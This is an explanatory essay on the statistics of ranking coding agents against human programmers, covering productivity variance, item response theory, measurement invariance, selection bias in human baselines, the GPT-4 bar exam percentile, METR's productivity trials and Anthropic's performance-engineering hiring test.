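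None of these ratios shows whether the slow people would be slow again on another task. Jørgensen examined this in *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*, using data from people who had each done several tasks. The largest dataset covers 494 developers, mostly professionals, who wrote the same ten programs in C during an American course on the Personal Software Process, a method for recording and improving one's own work. Jørgensen measured productivity as the logarithm of tasks completed per hour, so that equal differences represent equal ratios. After adjustment for task difficulty, the variance was 0.22 between developers and 0.13 within the same developer's results, so lasting differences between people made up 63% of the variation. They made up 64% in a smaller dataset with 20 Norwegian professionals and five tasks.

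So developers can be ranked, but only roughly. If speeds follow the lognormal curve that fitted nearly all of the course tasks, a variance of 0.22 makes the developer at the 90th percentile about 3.3 times as fast as the one at the 10th. On any single task the ratio is about 4.6, because luck adds to the spread. The 28 to 1 ratio was bound to mislead because the gap between fastest and slowest grows with the size of the group, even when developers differ no more in skill. On one task, it would typically be about 6 to 1 in a group of ten and 46 to 1 in a group of a thousand.

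Bill Nichols of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute had analysed the course data earlier and concluded, in *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020), that most of the differences came from a few very low performances. Jørgensen found a long tail of very high ones. Both descriptions can be right, because people who take four times the usual hours stand out when we count hours per task, and people who need a quarter of the usual hours stand out when we count tasks per hour. A developer's percentile is the same on both measures because it depends only on the order of the developers, not on the distances between them. An employer therefore cannot use percentiles alone to work out how much faster a developer at the 90th percentile is than one at the 80th.

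Years of experience are a poor guide to a developer's place in this order. On the course, people with more experience were slightly slower (a correlation of −0.27), and Jørgensen cites several other studies that found a weak link or none. Calling an agent a "senior engineer" is therefore a poor way to convey how fast it writes small programs. Senior engineers also do work that the course did not measure.

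### Why a single task sorts people poorly

Every measurement of skill contains some error. If the error has nothing to do with the skill, the variances add:

**observed variance = true variance + error variance**

The reliability of a test is the true variance divided by the observed variance. For one task on the course, it was 0.22 ÷ (0.22 + 0.13) = 0.63. Averaging over several tasks divides the error variance by the number of tasks but doesn't change the true variance, so ten tasks give a reliability of 0.22 ÷ (0.22 + 0.013) = 0.94.

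The table uses these figures to estimate, with 95% confidence, the true percentile range of a developer who was measured at the 90th percentile. It also shows how often a median developer would beat one who is truly at the 75th percentile.

| Tasks | Reliability | True percentile of someone who came out at the 90th | Chance that the median developer beats the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 43 to 99 | 27% |
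| 3 | 0.84 | 65 to 98 | 14% |
| 10 | 0.94 | 78 to 96 | 2% |

A developer who ranks first after one task may be an ordinary developer who had a good day. Percentiles from a test with only one or two problems have this weakness no matter how many people take the test, because adding people doesn't reduce the error in each person's score.

"Error" here includes both luck, such as spotting a bug early, and how well a task suits a particular person, perhaps because they did a similar job the year before. Jørgensen's data cannot separate the two because nobody did the same task twice, and a person who did would remember the first attempt. An agent can repeat a task with no memory of earlier attempts. Running it fifty times on one task averages out its luck but not any special strength or weakness it has on that task, which can be very large for agents.

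### Item response theory

Working times also leave out developers who fail the task. In another of Jørgensen's data sets, 100 professionals attempted a hard Java task and only 15 produced an acceptable solution. Among those 15, the developer at the 90th percentile was just 1.26 times as fast as the one at the 10th, so working times alone make the whole group look almost uniform even though most of it failed.

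Item response theory, a family of statistical models that test designers use, works from success and failure instead. It places people and tasks ("items") on the same scale. In a common version, the chance that a person succeeds at a task is:

**P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))**

Here θ (theta) is the person's ability and b is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The chance rises as θ increases relative to b. The task's discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance changes around that midpoint. Suppose a developer has an ability of 1. With a = 1, the chance of success is 88% on a task of difficulty −1, 50% on a task of difficulty 1, and 12% on a task of difficulty 3. With a = 2, the chances are 98%, 50% and 2%, so each task's result is better evidence of whether a developer's ability is above or below the task's difficulty.

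The Codeforces rating formula has the same form, but with an opponent's rating in place of the task's difficulty and one fixed slope. If a is also the same for every task, the task formula becomes the Rasch model, the simplest model in the family.

Nobody can observe θ or b directly, so a computer estimates both from a table of who solved what, choosing the values that make the results most likely. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so analysts often set the average ability in the human sample to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. If abilities follow a bell curve, a θ of 1 then corresponds to about the 84th percentile. The review *Item Response Theory* (2021) points out that once the difficulties of the tasks are known, a person needs to attempt only some of them to get a place on the scale. Analysts could then compare an agent and a developer who had worked on different tasks.

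Bergersen, Sjøberg and Dybå built a scale of this kind for programming in 2014. Over two days, 65 professional developers from eight countries solved 19 Java tasks, and the researchers fitted a Rasch model that allowed for partly correct solutions. The test's internal statistics were satisfactory, and its scores correlated with other measures of the developers as theory predicted. This is good evidence that professionals can be ranked on a single scale of skill at short Java tasks. The scale would give only coarse percentiles, since each of the 65 developers accounts for about 1.5 percentile points and only a handful are near the top of the range.

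Researchers now apply the same models to software. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) applies the Rasch model to benchmarks for coding agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a similar curve for its time horizons, measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. A scale fitted only to agents can rank them against one another, but it can't place them in a human percentile because it includes no people.

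### Does an agent fit a scale built on people?

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue that a test must show measurement invariance before it can place an agent on a human scale. A test is invariant if members of different groups who have the same level of the trait also have the same chances of giving each answer. Test designers check this between men and women, or between speakers of different languages. Without it, equal scores need not mean equal ability. Sühr and colleagues compare giving human tests to AI without this check to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, which may well produce a number even though the arm has no heart.

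A task that breaks the rule shows differential item functioning, which means that two test-takers with the same overall ability, usually estimated by their total score, have different chances of success on that task. The invented example below has four kinds of task that are equally hard for people, in that the median programmer solves six out of ten of each kind.

| Kind of task | Median programmer | Agent |
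|---|---|---|
| Self-contained algorithm | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Bug with a test that reproduces it | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Change to a large program with unwritten conventions | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Vague request that requires questions to the client | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Total | 24 of 40 | 24 of 40 |

The Rasch model would give both the same θ, because θ depends only on their total scores when they attempt the same tasks. It would then predict a 60% chance of success on every task, which is right for the programmer but wrong for the agent on all four kinds of task.

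Suppose the designer changes the mix of tasks but keeps the total at 40. Assume that people's total scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 on every version.

| Tasks of each kind, in the order above | Median programmer | Agent | Agent's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 10, 5, 5 | 24 | 31.5 | 93 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 24 | 24 | 50 |
| 5, 5, 10, 20 | 24 | 16.5 | 7 |

The agent has not changed, and the median programmer would find the three tests equally difficult. Real skill profiles can be nearly this uneven. On interactive contest problems, o4-mini-high's rating was about 600 points below its overall rating, a gap that would span many percentile points near the middle of the Codeforces scale.

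#### Studies with people and models on the same items

How badly models break the rule seems to depend on the subject. *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (2024) estimated the difficulty of college algebra questions separately from people's answers and from language models' answers. The two sets of estimates had a rank correlation of 0.87 for GPT-3.5 and 0.78 for GPT-4, so questions that were hard for people were mostly hard for the models too. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) compared 18 models with human test-takers on multiple-choice questions in three subjects. They found weaker agreement, though it was better in reading comprehension than in the other two subjects.

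It is also not enough for models and people to agree on which questions are harder. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews cases in which models ranked questions roughly as people did but misjudged how hard they were. In one, the typical error was 1.90 on a scale where all the questions lay between −2 and 2. These studies tested whether models could stand in for students in exam trials, and did not aim to rank the models. They are still relevant because a human percentile depends on how hard the questions are for people.

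Other researchers have put people and AI systems into a single statistical model. According to *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), Gor and colleagues did this in 2024 with 155 people and about 70 AI systems, and modeled each as having several skills instead of one ability. The same paper describes a 2026 comparison of four language models with three physicians on 50 clinical scenarios, which counted repeated runs of a model as separate respondents. This makes the sample look larger than it is, because runs of the same model share its strengths and blind spots. Three physicians are also too few to show how physicians vary.

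Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, are more hopeful about a common scale. They argue that people and AI systems tend to fail on the same items once researchers find a good measure of difficulty, citing experiments with addition and anagrams as well as METR's data on task length. They propose 18 scales for kinds of capability and knowledge, each tied to the share of the world's population that would succeed. If each level is ten times as rare as the one before, one person in a hundred can solve an item at level 2. When they adjusted the scales to human data, current AI ranked higher on knowledge than on the other dimensions. But the human data came from school and reasoning tests, and a language model estimated how the rest of the world would have done. The world's population, like adults in general, is also a poor reference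 group for programming.

None of these studies used programming tasks. The closest programming equivalent is contest data, where thousands of people and several models have attempted the same problems, but those problems come from only one row of the table above.

A formal test for differential item functioning in programming could compare people and agents with similar total scores, task by task. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, by Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, has already applied this method to chatbots in education. The method fails if every agent outscores every person, because no agent can then be matched with a person. Designers of human exams often remove tasks that show a difference because they consider them unfair to one group. Removing such tasks from a test of agents would be a mistake, because a buyer needs to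 know which tasks an agent is unexpectedly bad at.

#### Comparing the code itself

Another approach is to grade the code that people and agents write, regardless of whether it succeeds. Temkulkiat, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2026), in *When is Generated Code Difficult to Comprehend?*, used a program that sorts Python constructs into six levels, from A1 to C2, modelled on the European scale for foreign languages. An "if" statement is A1, while a metaclass, which is a class that creates other classes, is C2. They examined only accepted changes, from 39 projects to which both people and agents (Copilot, Cursor and Devin) had contributed.

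The two profiles were very similar. Constructs from the two lowest levels made up more than 88% of the code in both. Agents used slightly more C1 constructs (1.12% against 0.85%) and people slightly more C2 (0.57% against 0.42%). These results can help a team judge whether its members will be able to read an agent's code. They do not rank the agents by skill, because the levels reflect how advanced a construct is, not whether the program works. Good programmers often choose simpler constructs, and the sample left out rejected changes, where differences in skill would be easiest to see.

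### One number or several

One reason to use a single number is that people who are good at one task tend to be good at others. On the Personal Software Process course, the 63% share of lasting differences means that developers' speeds on pairs of the ten tasks had an average correlation of about 0.63, after adjusting for task difficulty. The Rasch model fit the Java results of Bergersen and colleagues well enough to support one score per developer. A single score is also useful to employers, who must accept or reject a candidate as a whole, and it may give somebody choosing between two agents a starting point.

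Some old evidence suggests that a single score suits beginners better than experts. Sackman and colleagues gave their subjects a written test of programming knowledge. Scores correlated with trainees' course grades but showed no detectable link with experienced programmers' performance. They suggested that a general programming skill dominates at first and then splits into specialised skills. The study had only twelve experienced programmers and nine trainees, too few to establish more than a hypothesis. If it is right, a single scale works worst for professionals, the group people most want to compare agents with.

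Derek Jones, who writes about evidence in software engineering, argues in a January 2025 blog post, *Comparing developer/LLM coding performance*, that no effective measure of developer performance exists, so claims that models outperform developers are "meaningless". Jones also criticises researchers for testing people on a few very complicated tasks when most development work is mundane. Judging by the reliability figures above, a few tasks with about ten people on each leave wide margins of error.

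It is hard to say whether skill at the whole job can be put on one scale. The course data and the Java test cover only individual programming, and Jørgensen lists design, communication with clients and coordination with colleagues among the things left out. But Jones goes too far about narrower claims. Developers' speeds on small programs are repeatable enough to measure, and whether a program works does not depend on who wrote it. For the same reason, the objection of Sühr and colleagues has more force against a claim that a model has a certain personality or intelligence than against a claim that an agent solved more of forty tasks than 80% of a group did. The second claim is only a count, and extending it to tasks that were not on the test needs further justification. The correlation between tasks gives some justification for doing this with a person, but doing it with an agent requires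 evidence about agents, and the uneven profiles found so far suggest that it would often be unjustified.

Multidimensional item response theory is a compromise that uses a separate θ for each kind of skill. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives the example of recognising a person, which can draw on separate abilities to recognise faces and voices. An evaluator could similarly give an agent one percentile for algorithms and another for changes to large programs. Each percentile would need its own set of tasks. With three tasks per skill, the reliability would again be only about 0.84, even if those tasks were no noisier than the ones on the course.

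Anyone who still wants an overall figure has to decide how much each skill counts. Most benchmarks set these weights by accident. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a plain average gives law nearly six times the weight. SWE-bench favours skill with Django in the same way. A claim about developers in general would need weights based on how developers spend their time, which differs between a bank, a games studio and a two-person start-up.

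## Which programmers are in the comparison group, and who is missing?

Even a well-chosen set of tasks can rank an agent only among the people who attempted them. Nearly all of those people had a reason to take part, such as a prize, a job, a fee or an interest in the research. If they are better or worse at the tasks than the programmers a claim is about, the percentile is distorted by a selection effect, a systematic difference between the people or tasks measured and those the claim is about. Testing more people of the same kind makes the percentile more precise but does not remove the distortion.

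### How a skewed sample changes the percentile

The size of the distortion is easy to calculate if skill follows a bell curve. Suppose all developers average 0 on some scale of skill, with a standard deviation of 1, and a sample of them averages m, with a standard deviation of s. If an agent is z of the sample's standard deviations above the sample's average, its position among all developers is:

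**standard deviations above the average developer = m + s × z**

If a sample averages one standard deviation above the average for all developers and has the same spread, m and s are both 1. An agent at the 84th percentile of this sample is one standard deviation above the sample's average and two above the average for all developers, which puts it at about the 98th percentile of all developers. If the sample instead averages one standard deviation below all developers, an agent at its 84th percentile is only as good as the average developer.

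| Agent's percentile in the sample | Among all developers, if the sample is one standard deviation stronger | Among all developers, if the sample is one standard deviation weaker |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39 | 1 |
| 50 | 84 | 16 |
| 84 | 98 | 50 |
| 90 | 99 | 61 |
| 99 | 99.96 | 91 |

A strong sample therefore makes an agent look worse than it would among all developers, and a weak one makes it look better.

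The assumption of equal spread is often wrong, because people who pass through the same filter tend to resemble one another. If only the best 38% of developers took a test, they would also average one standard deviation above the whole profession, but their own standard deviation would be only about 0.55 of the profession's. The 84th percentile of this group would be the 94th percentile of all developers, not the 98th, as equal spread would imply. For most real samples nobody has measured m or s, so readers can usually estimate only the direction of the error.

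Burnell and colleagues warn that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability. For example, a random sample of 100 developers has only about a 10% chance of including anyone from the best one in a thousand, so an agent could beat all 100 and still be well below the best.

### Who takes part

People who enter contests usually enjoy them and practise for them. Those who do badly have a reason to stop, and national selection rounds remove most of the rest before an olympiad. Entrants are therefore probably better at contest problems than developers in general, which lowers the agent's percentile. But open contests also attract many beginners. One Codeforces profile shows 24,307th place in a January 2026 round for lower-rated contestants, with one problem solved. Entrants' advantage also shrinks on other kinds of work. If contest skill had a correlation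 of 0.5 with skill at another task, people selected for being one standard deviation better at contests would average only half a standard deviation better at that task.

Job applicants can be weaker than the profession because unsuccessful people keep applying. Suppose 80 strong developers each apply to two companies before finding a job, while 20 weak ones each apply to 20. The weak developers are 20% of the people but send 400 of the 560 applications, or 71%. An agent that beats all the weak developers and none of the strong ones would be at the 71st percentile of applications but the 20th percentile of developers. Other filters make the tested group stronger, since famous employers attract strong candidates and many companies reject weak ones before giving them a test. Developers who are happy in their jobs are missing from the group because they don't apply.

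Evaluators sometimes pay people, called baseliners, to supply a human baseline. Developers with demanding, well-paid jobs have the least reason to accept, so a modest fee may leave a weaker sample and raise the agent's percentile. Baseliners paid by the hour, whatever the result, also have little reason to hurry. Recruiting from leading companies strengthens the sample and lowers the agent's percentile. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI systems plan experiments in AI research. They recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became the baseline. The best of three random attempts falls, on average, at the 75th percentile of all attempts, so an AI system that only matches this kind of baseline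 has probably beaten the typical expert in an already select group.

Open-source contributors have a more specific advantage. The 16 developers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) worked on projects they had contributed to for an average of five years, making about 1,500 changes each. Few other developers could match them on that code, so an agent ranked against them on it would get a percentile that was very low for its skill. They would lose much of this advantage on an unfamiliar program.

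University researchers can easily recruit students, but most students have little professional experience. On tasks that need such experience, comparing an agent with students makes it look better than comparing it with professionals would. On contest problems, students may make the agent look worse, since those who train for an international final would probably beat most working developers. Readers therefore need to know what the test involved, as well as that the participants were students, to tell the direction of the error.

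Weighting can correct some of these differences. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, weights responses to its annual developer survey by the estimated number of professional developers in each region. It also sets the share of students and unemployed people at 17% in every country. An evaluator could adjust a human baseline similarly, for example by giving more weight to results from an underrepresented country. This works only for characteristics that the evaluator has recorded and whose true shares are known. If better developers are less likely to take part within every country and type of job, weighting by country and job won't correct for their absence.

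### How many developers are missing

Codeforces is a huge sample by the standards of this field but covers a tiny part of the profession. *2024 Codeforces Rating Distribution + rating percentiles* (123gjweq2, 2024) counted 89,352 active users, meaning people who had entered at least six contests and had taken part in the last six months. For the same year, JetBrains (2025) estimated that there were 19.6 million professional developers worldwide, about 220 for every active contestant. Many contestants are students, so the share of professionals who compete must be smaller than this ratio suggests.

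Even if every active contestant were a professional developer, they would make up less than half a percent of all professional developers. An agent that outscored 90% of the contestants would be certain to outscore only about 0.4% of all professional developers. Its rank among the rest would depend on how we assume they would have scored. It is reasonable to assume that most of them would do worse on contest problems, but the Codeforces ratings do not test this.

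Estimates of the whole population also differ widely. JetBrains estimated 19.6 million developers for 2024, but its 2023 method would have given 13.4 million, and most of the rise from the previous estimate came from the change in method. JetBrains' *Developer Ecosystem Data Playground* gives 20.8 million for 2025. *Global Developer Population* (2025), by the market research company SlashData, gives 48.4 million developers of all kinds.

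Part of the gap comes from different definitions. JetBrains counts only employed people, although it includes testers, data analysts and database administrators, while SlashData also counts students and hobbyists. But *There are 47 Million Developers in the World*, by Bilic Arar, gives SlashData's figure for professionals alone as 36.5 million at the start of 2025, which is still far above JetBrains' count. JetBrains starts from national labour statistics and uses data from neighbouring countries where those are missing. It reports an average error of 14% when it checks its model against later data, which is much too small to explain the difference.

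The definition of "programmer" can change an agent's percentile considerably. Suppose an agent outscores 60% of 20 million developers. If a broader definition adds 16 million people who program less often, and the agent outscores 90% of them, it outscores 26.4 million of 36 million people and moves from the 60th percentile to the 73rd.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The clearest example of a percentile that depended on the comparison group comes from law. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had scored in the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated version of the bar exam, the US test for a licence to practise law. News outlets and legal scholars repeated the figure widely. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for its source. OpenAI's technical report gave none, but an early paper by the researchers who had run the simulated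 exam mentioned a percentile chart from a recent sitting.

GPT-4's reported score was 298 out of 400, with 158 from multiple-choice questions and 140 from essays. That score is close to the 90th percentile on a chart for the February sitting in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In February 2021, for example, Illinois had 426 repeat takers and 284 first-time takers. The median score on the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July. Martínez worked out where GPT-4's score would fall in other groups.

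| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | about 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July takers | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time takers | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| People who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

The figures for February and July come from the Illinois charts. No official distribution exists for first-time takers, so Martínez estimated one, assuming a bell curve with an average of 287.6 and calculating its spread from the pass rate in New York. For people who passed, Martínez removed every score below 270, the most common pass mark. The arithmetic is simple. Of every 100 first-time takers, GPT-4 outscored about 62, but 31 of those had failed. That leaves 31 of the 69 who passed, or 45%. (The paper's abstract gives about 48%, which matches the entry for a score of 300 in one of its tables.)

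The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Better data could not fully settle this dispute, because it is partly about which group the percentile is supposed to describe. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez as saying that the most accurate comparison was with first-time takers, or with people who passed if the figure was meant to compare GPT-4 with an actual lawyer. Most readers of "top 10%" probably had something like the second comparison in mind, and GPT-4 ranked slightly below the middle of that group.

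The score was also less certain than it looked. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result but found that the lawyers who graded the essays had no official rubric or training in bar exam grading, and at first knew which answers were GPT-4's. Even with the score held fixed, changing the comparison group had a large effect on GPT-4's ranking.

Evaluators of coding agents have less information about human performance than Martínez did. Programming has no general licensing exam, so there is no pass mark to separate qualified programmers from the rest and no official record of how each group scores.

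### What evaluators report about their human samples

Poor documentation is common in AI evaluation. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of foundation models, the large general models behind most AI products. They drew on research in measurement theory and AI evaluation to write a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting a baseline, then used it to examine the 115 studies. They concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably, even though developers often claim "super-human" performance. The review covers AI evaluation in general, so it does not show whether programming baselines are better or worse than others.

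*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, covers details that readers also need when the comparison group is programmers. Evaluators must state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. They must also describe any difference between the human test and the AI test. If they summarise the human results with something other than the average or the measure used for the model, they must say why.

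The last rule matters for percentiles because a single figure for human performance can hide a wide range of scores. "Above the human baseline" might mean above the average person, above the best of three or above everyone. If an evaluator publishes each person's score, readers can work out the percentile, and the recruitment details help them judge whom it applies to.

### Two trials at METR

Documentation can't help if the people an evaluator needs refuse to take part. Two trials by METR show how quickly refusals became a problem when developers were asked to program without AI. The trials measured how much AI speeds developers up, so they didn't give agents a percentile rank. But developers had to do half of the work in each trial without AI, the same condition an unaided human baseline requires.

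The first trial ran from February to June 2025. As Becker and colleagues describe, 16 developers listed real tasks from their own open-source projects and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then assigned each of 246 tasks at random to one of the two conditions. Tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid $150 an hour. When developers could use AI, most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The main measure was:

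**change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1**

The researchers also adjusted for each task's forecast difficulty. Work took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts a 38% cut.

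The choice of developers may have contributed to this result. They knew their projects unusually well, and the projects were old and large, averaging more than a million lines of code. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew better. Becker and colleagues therefore warned against applying the result, which dates from early 2025, to other settings or to later models.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). The trial had data from 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. This time METR paid developers $50 an hour.

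| Trial and group | Developers | Estimated change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero effect. METR still believed that AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, and that its own figures understated the speedup. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take AI two hours but take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an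 Uber.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it cuts the total from 20 hours to 15, or by 25%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial covers only the other six, and AI cuts their total from 12 hours to 11, or by about 8%. Random assignment can't correct for this, because the withheld tasks were never in the trial.

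METR thought the lower pay had made the selection worse. It also found other problems with the comparison. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI for it, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. Others wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other. Developers who did something else while an agent ran also had difficulty recording their working time.

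An outside analyst, TFD (2026), tried to estimate how much of the speedup the selection could hide, using METR's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. TFD found that AI saved 6% of the time overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour. A rough adjustment for missing people and tasks raised the estimate to 20%, assuming that half of the sample is missing and that the missing half resembles the cases with the largest gains. TFD deliberately chose values that favour a large speedup. METR thought selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, so 20% is better read as an illustration than as an estimate of the true effect.

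### The disappearing unaided baseline

A test that ranks agents usually has fixed tasks, so participants can't leave out the ones they dislike, but they can still decline the test or quit partway through. The effect on an agent's percentile is hard to predict. If the most skilled developers are also the keenest users of AI, a sample of people working without AI will lack them, and the agent will rank too high. But heavy users may have lost some of their skill at working alone, in which case their absence will make the sample stronger and the agent will rank too low.

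METR (2026) expects that persuading people to join trials may become even more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows. It surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence because it had to estimate salaries with an AI model, answers varied enormously, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. It has considered higher pay, shorter experiments, fixed tasks, and having each person work entirely with or entirely without AI, but admits that the last option would probably make more people decline.

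Some analysts already work without an unaided comparison group. Epoch AI, a research organisation, asked language models to estimate how long AI-assisted engineering work would have taken without AI. It described the estimates as noisy and the implied time saving as an upper limit, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. Estimates of this kind can't show what percentage of human programmers an agent outperforms, because nobody attempted the tasks unaided.

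Programmers who do agree to work without AI may have become worse at it. In a reply that Willison reproduces in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a blog post named after the first METR study, the study's co-author Nate Rush suggested that long experience with AI might have this effect. That would increase the measured benefit of AI even if AI had not improved. Similarly, if unaided skill fell by 0.3 standard deviations across the profession, an agent at the median would rise to the 62nd percentile without improving.

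### Should the human comparison group use AI?

A comparison group working without AI tools keeps human skill separate from machine skill and provides a more stable reference. Evaluators can compare agents from different years with the same human results, provided the tasks stay secret. An aided group's scores depend on the AI tools available at the time. A group that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 would be a poor guide to what developers can do with the agents of December 2026.

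An aided group has the advantage of resembling the people who now do the work. An agent's high rank against unaided programmers could mislead an employer, because many developers are giving up working that way. Aided programmers are also easier to recruit and less tempted to break the rules.

Letting the human group use AI could lower or raise the agent's rank, depending on the task and the date. In METR's first trial, the developers were slower with AI. On a test with a tight time limit, letting those developers use AI could have reduced their scores and raised the agent's percentile. By late 2025 the effect had probably reversed.

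A third option is to give everyone AI for part of the work and test the rest. In *TasteVal*, experts and AI systems decided which experiments to run, and the same coding agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, carried them out for both. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.5 reached scores comparable to the best expert attempts in less than half the computing time, although the confidence interval was wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times as efficient. Because both sides used the same coding agent, the difference mostly reflects how well they chose and interpreted experiments. A similar test for software developers could give people and agents the same tool for writing code and compare how well they plan changes or find faults in the result, though the resulting percentile would cover only those skills.

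An evaluator who can recruit only AI-aided programmers may be able to use older results for the unaided comparison. Unaided scores that researchers collected before agents became common, on tasks they never published, are especially valuable because nobody can go back and test programmers as they were then.

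## What does it show when an agent outscores job applicants on a hiring test?

Employers hold many human scores on unpublished programming tasks. A company that gives every applicant the same test can run an agent on it and see where the agent would have placed. Applicants are a selected group, but a hiring test has an advantage over a contest because its designer usually chose the tasks to resemble the job.

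The best-documented case is Anthropic's hiring test for performance engineers, who make programs run faster on particular chips. Tristan Hume, who designed the test, described its history in January 2026.

### Anthropic's test

Hume spent two weeks building the test after November 2023, when Anthropic was buying more AI chips than its few performance engineers could handle. Applicants rewrite a working but slow program to run faster on an imaginary chip, which Hume simulated in Python. The score is the number of clock cycles (the chip's basic time steps) the program takes to finish, so a lower score is better.

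The starting program does one operation at a time, while the chip can do many at once. *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (sambhavg, 2026) reports that in the version Anthropic later released, the chip can perform up to 12 operations on single numbers and six on groups of eight numbers in each cycle, but only two loads from memory. Much of the skill is in rearranging the work to fill most of these slots. Hume avoided problems that depend on a single insight and made the task deep enough that even strong applicants would not finish. This spreads out the scores, which helps separate good applicants from very good ones.

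Applicants initially had four hours. They could use AI tools, an exception to Anthropic's usual rule for take-home tests. About 1,000 people completed the test over roughly a year and a half, and it helped the company hire most of its performance engineering team.

### How Claude overtook the applicants

By May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have done better if they had left the whole task to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hume then tried a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4, which beat almost all of the applicants' four-hour results.

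In response, Hume found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and made it the start of a second version. Applicants now received a program that already ran in 18,532 cycles, about eight times as fast as the original starting point of 147,734. Hume also cut the time limit to two hours because finding four free hours was delaying some applications by weeks.

The second version lasted several months. Hume then watched Claude Code work on it for two hours with a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. The agent reached the pass mark in under an hour, then stopped at what looked like a hard limit on how fast the chip could fetch data from memory. Most people stop there too. When Hume told the agent what cycle count was achievable, it found a way around the limit and matched the best human result for two hours of work.

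Anthropic also ran the model in a stronger harness that used more computing power, and there it beat the best score a human had achieved in two hours. The table gives the results that Anthropic (2026) published when it released the test, all for the second version.

| Model and set-up | Time | Cycles | Speed relative to the starting program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, stronger harness | many hours | 2,164 | 8.6 times |
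| Claude Opus 4.5, ordinary Claude Code session | about 2 hours | 1,790 | 10.4 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5, stronger harness | 2 hours | 1,579 | 11.7 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, stronger harness | many more than 2 hours | 1,548 | 12.0 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5, stronger harness | 11.5 hours | 1,487 | 12.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5, improved harness | many hours | 1,363 | 13.6 times |

The best human result within two hours was about 1,790 cycles, so the harness won by about 12%. Some retellings report the tie as a win. According to a documentation page on Mintlify, for example, Opus 4.5 exceeded the best human with 1,790 cycles, but Anthropic describes that score as approximately a match.

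### How fair was the comparison?

The result is harder to interpret because applicants could use AI. To beat the best two-hour score, Opus 4.5 had to outdo a skilled engineer working with Claude 4, which was probably harder than beating the best unaided score would have been. But other applicants may have used AI badly or not at all, and the tools improved while the test was in use. The agent's percentile is therefore its rank among people with a mixture of tools, and Hume does not separate their scores by the tools they used.

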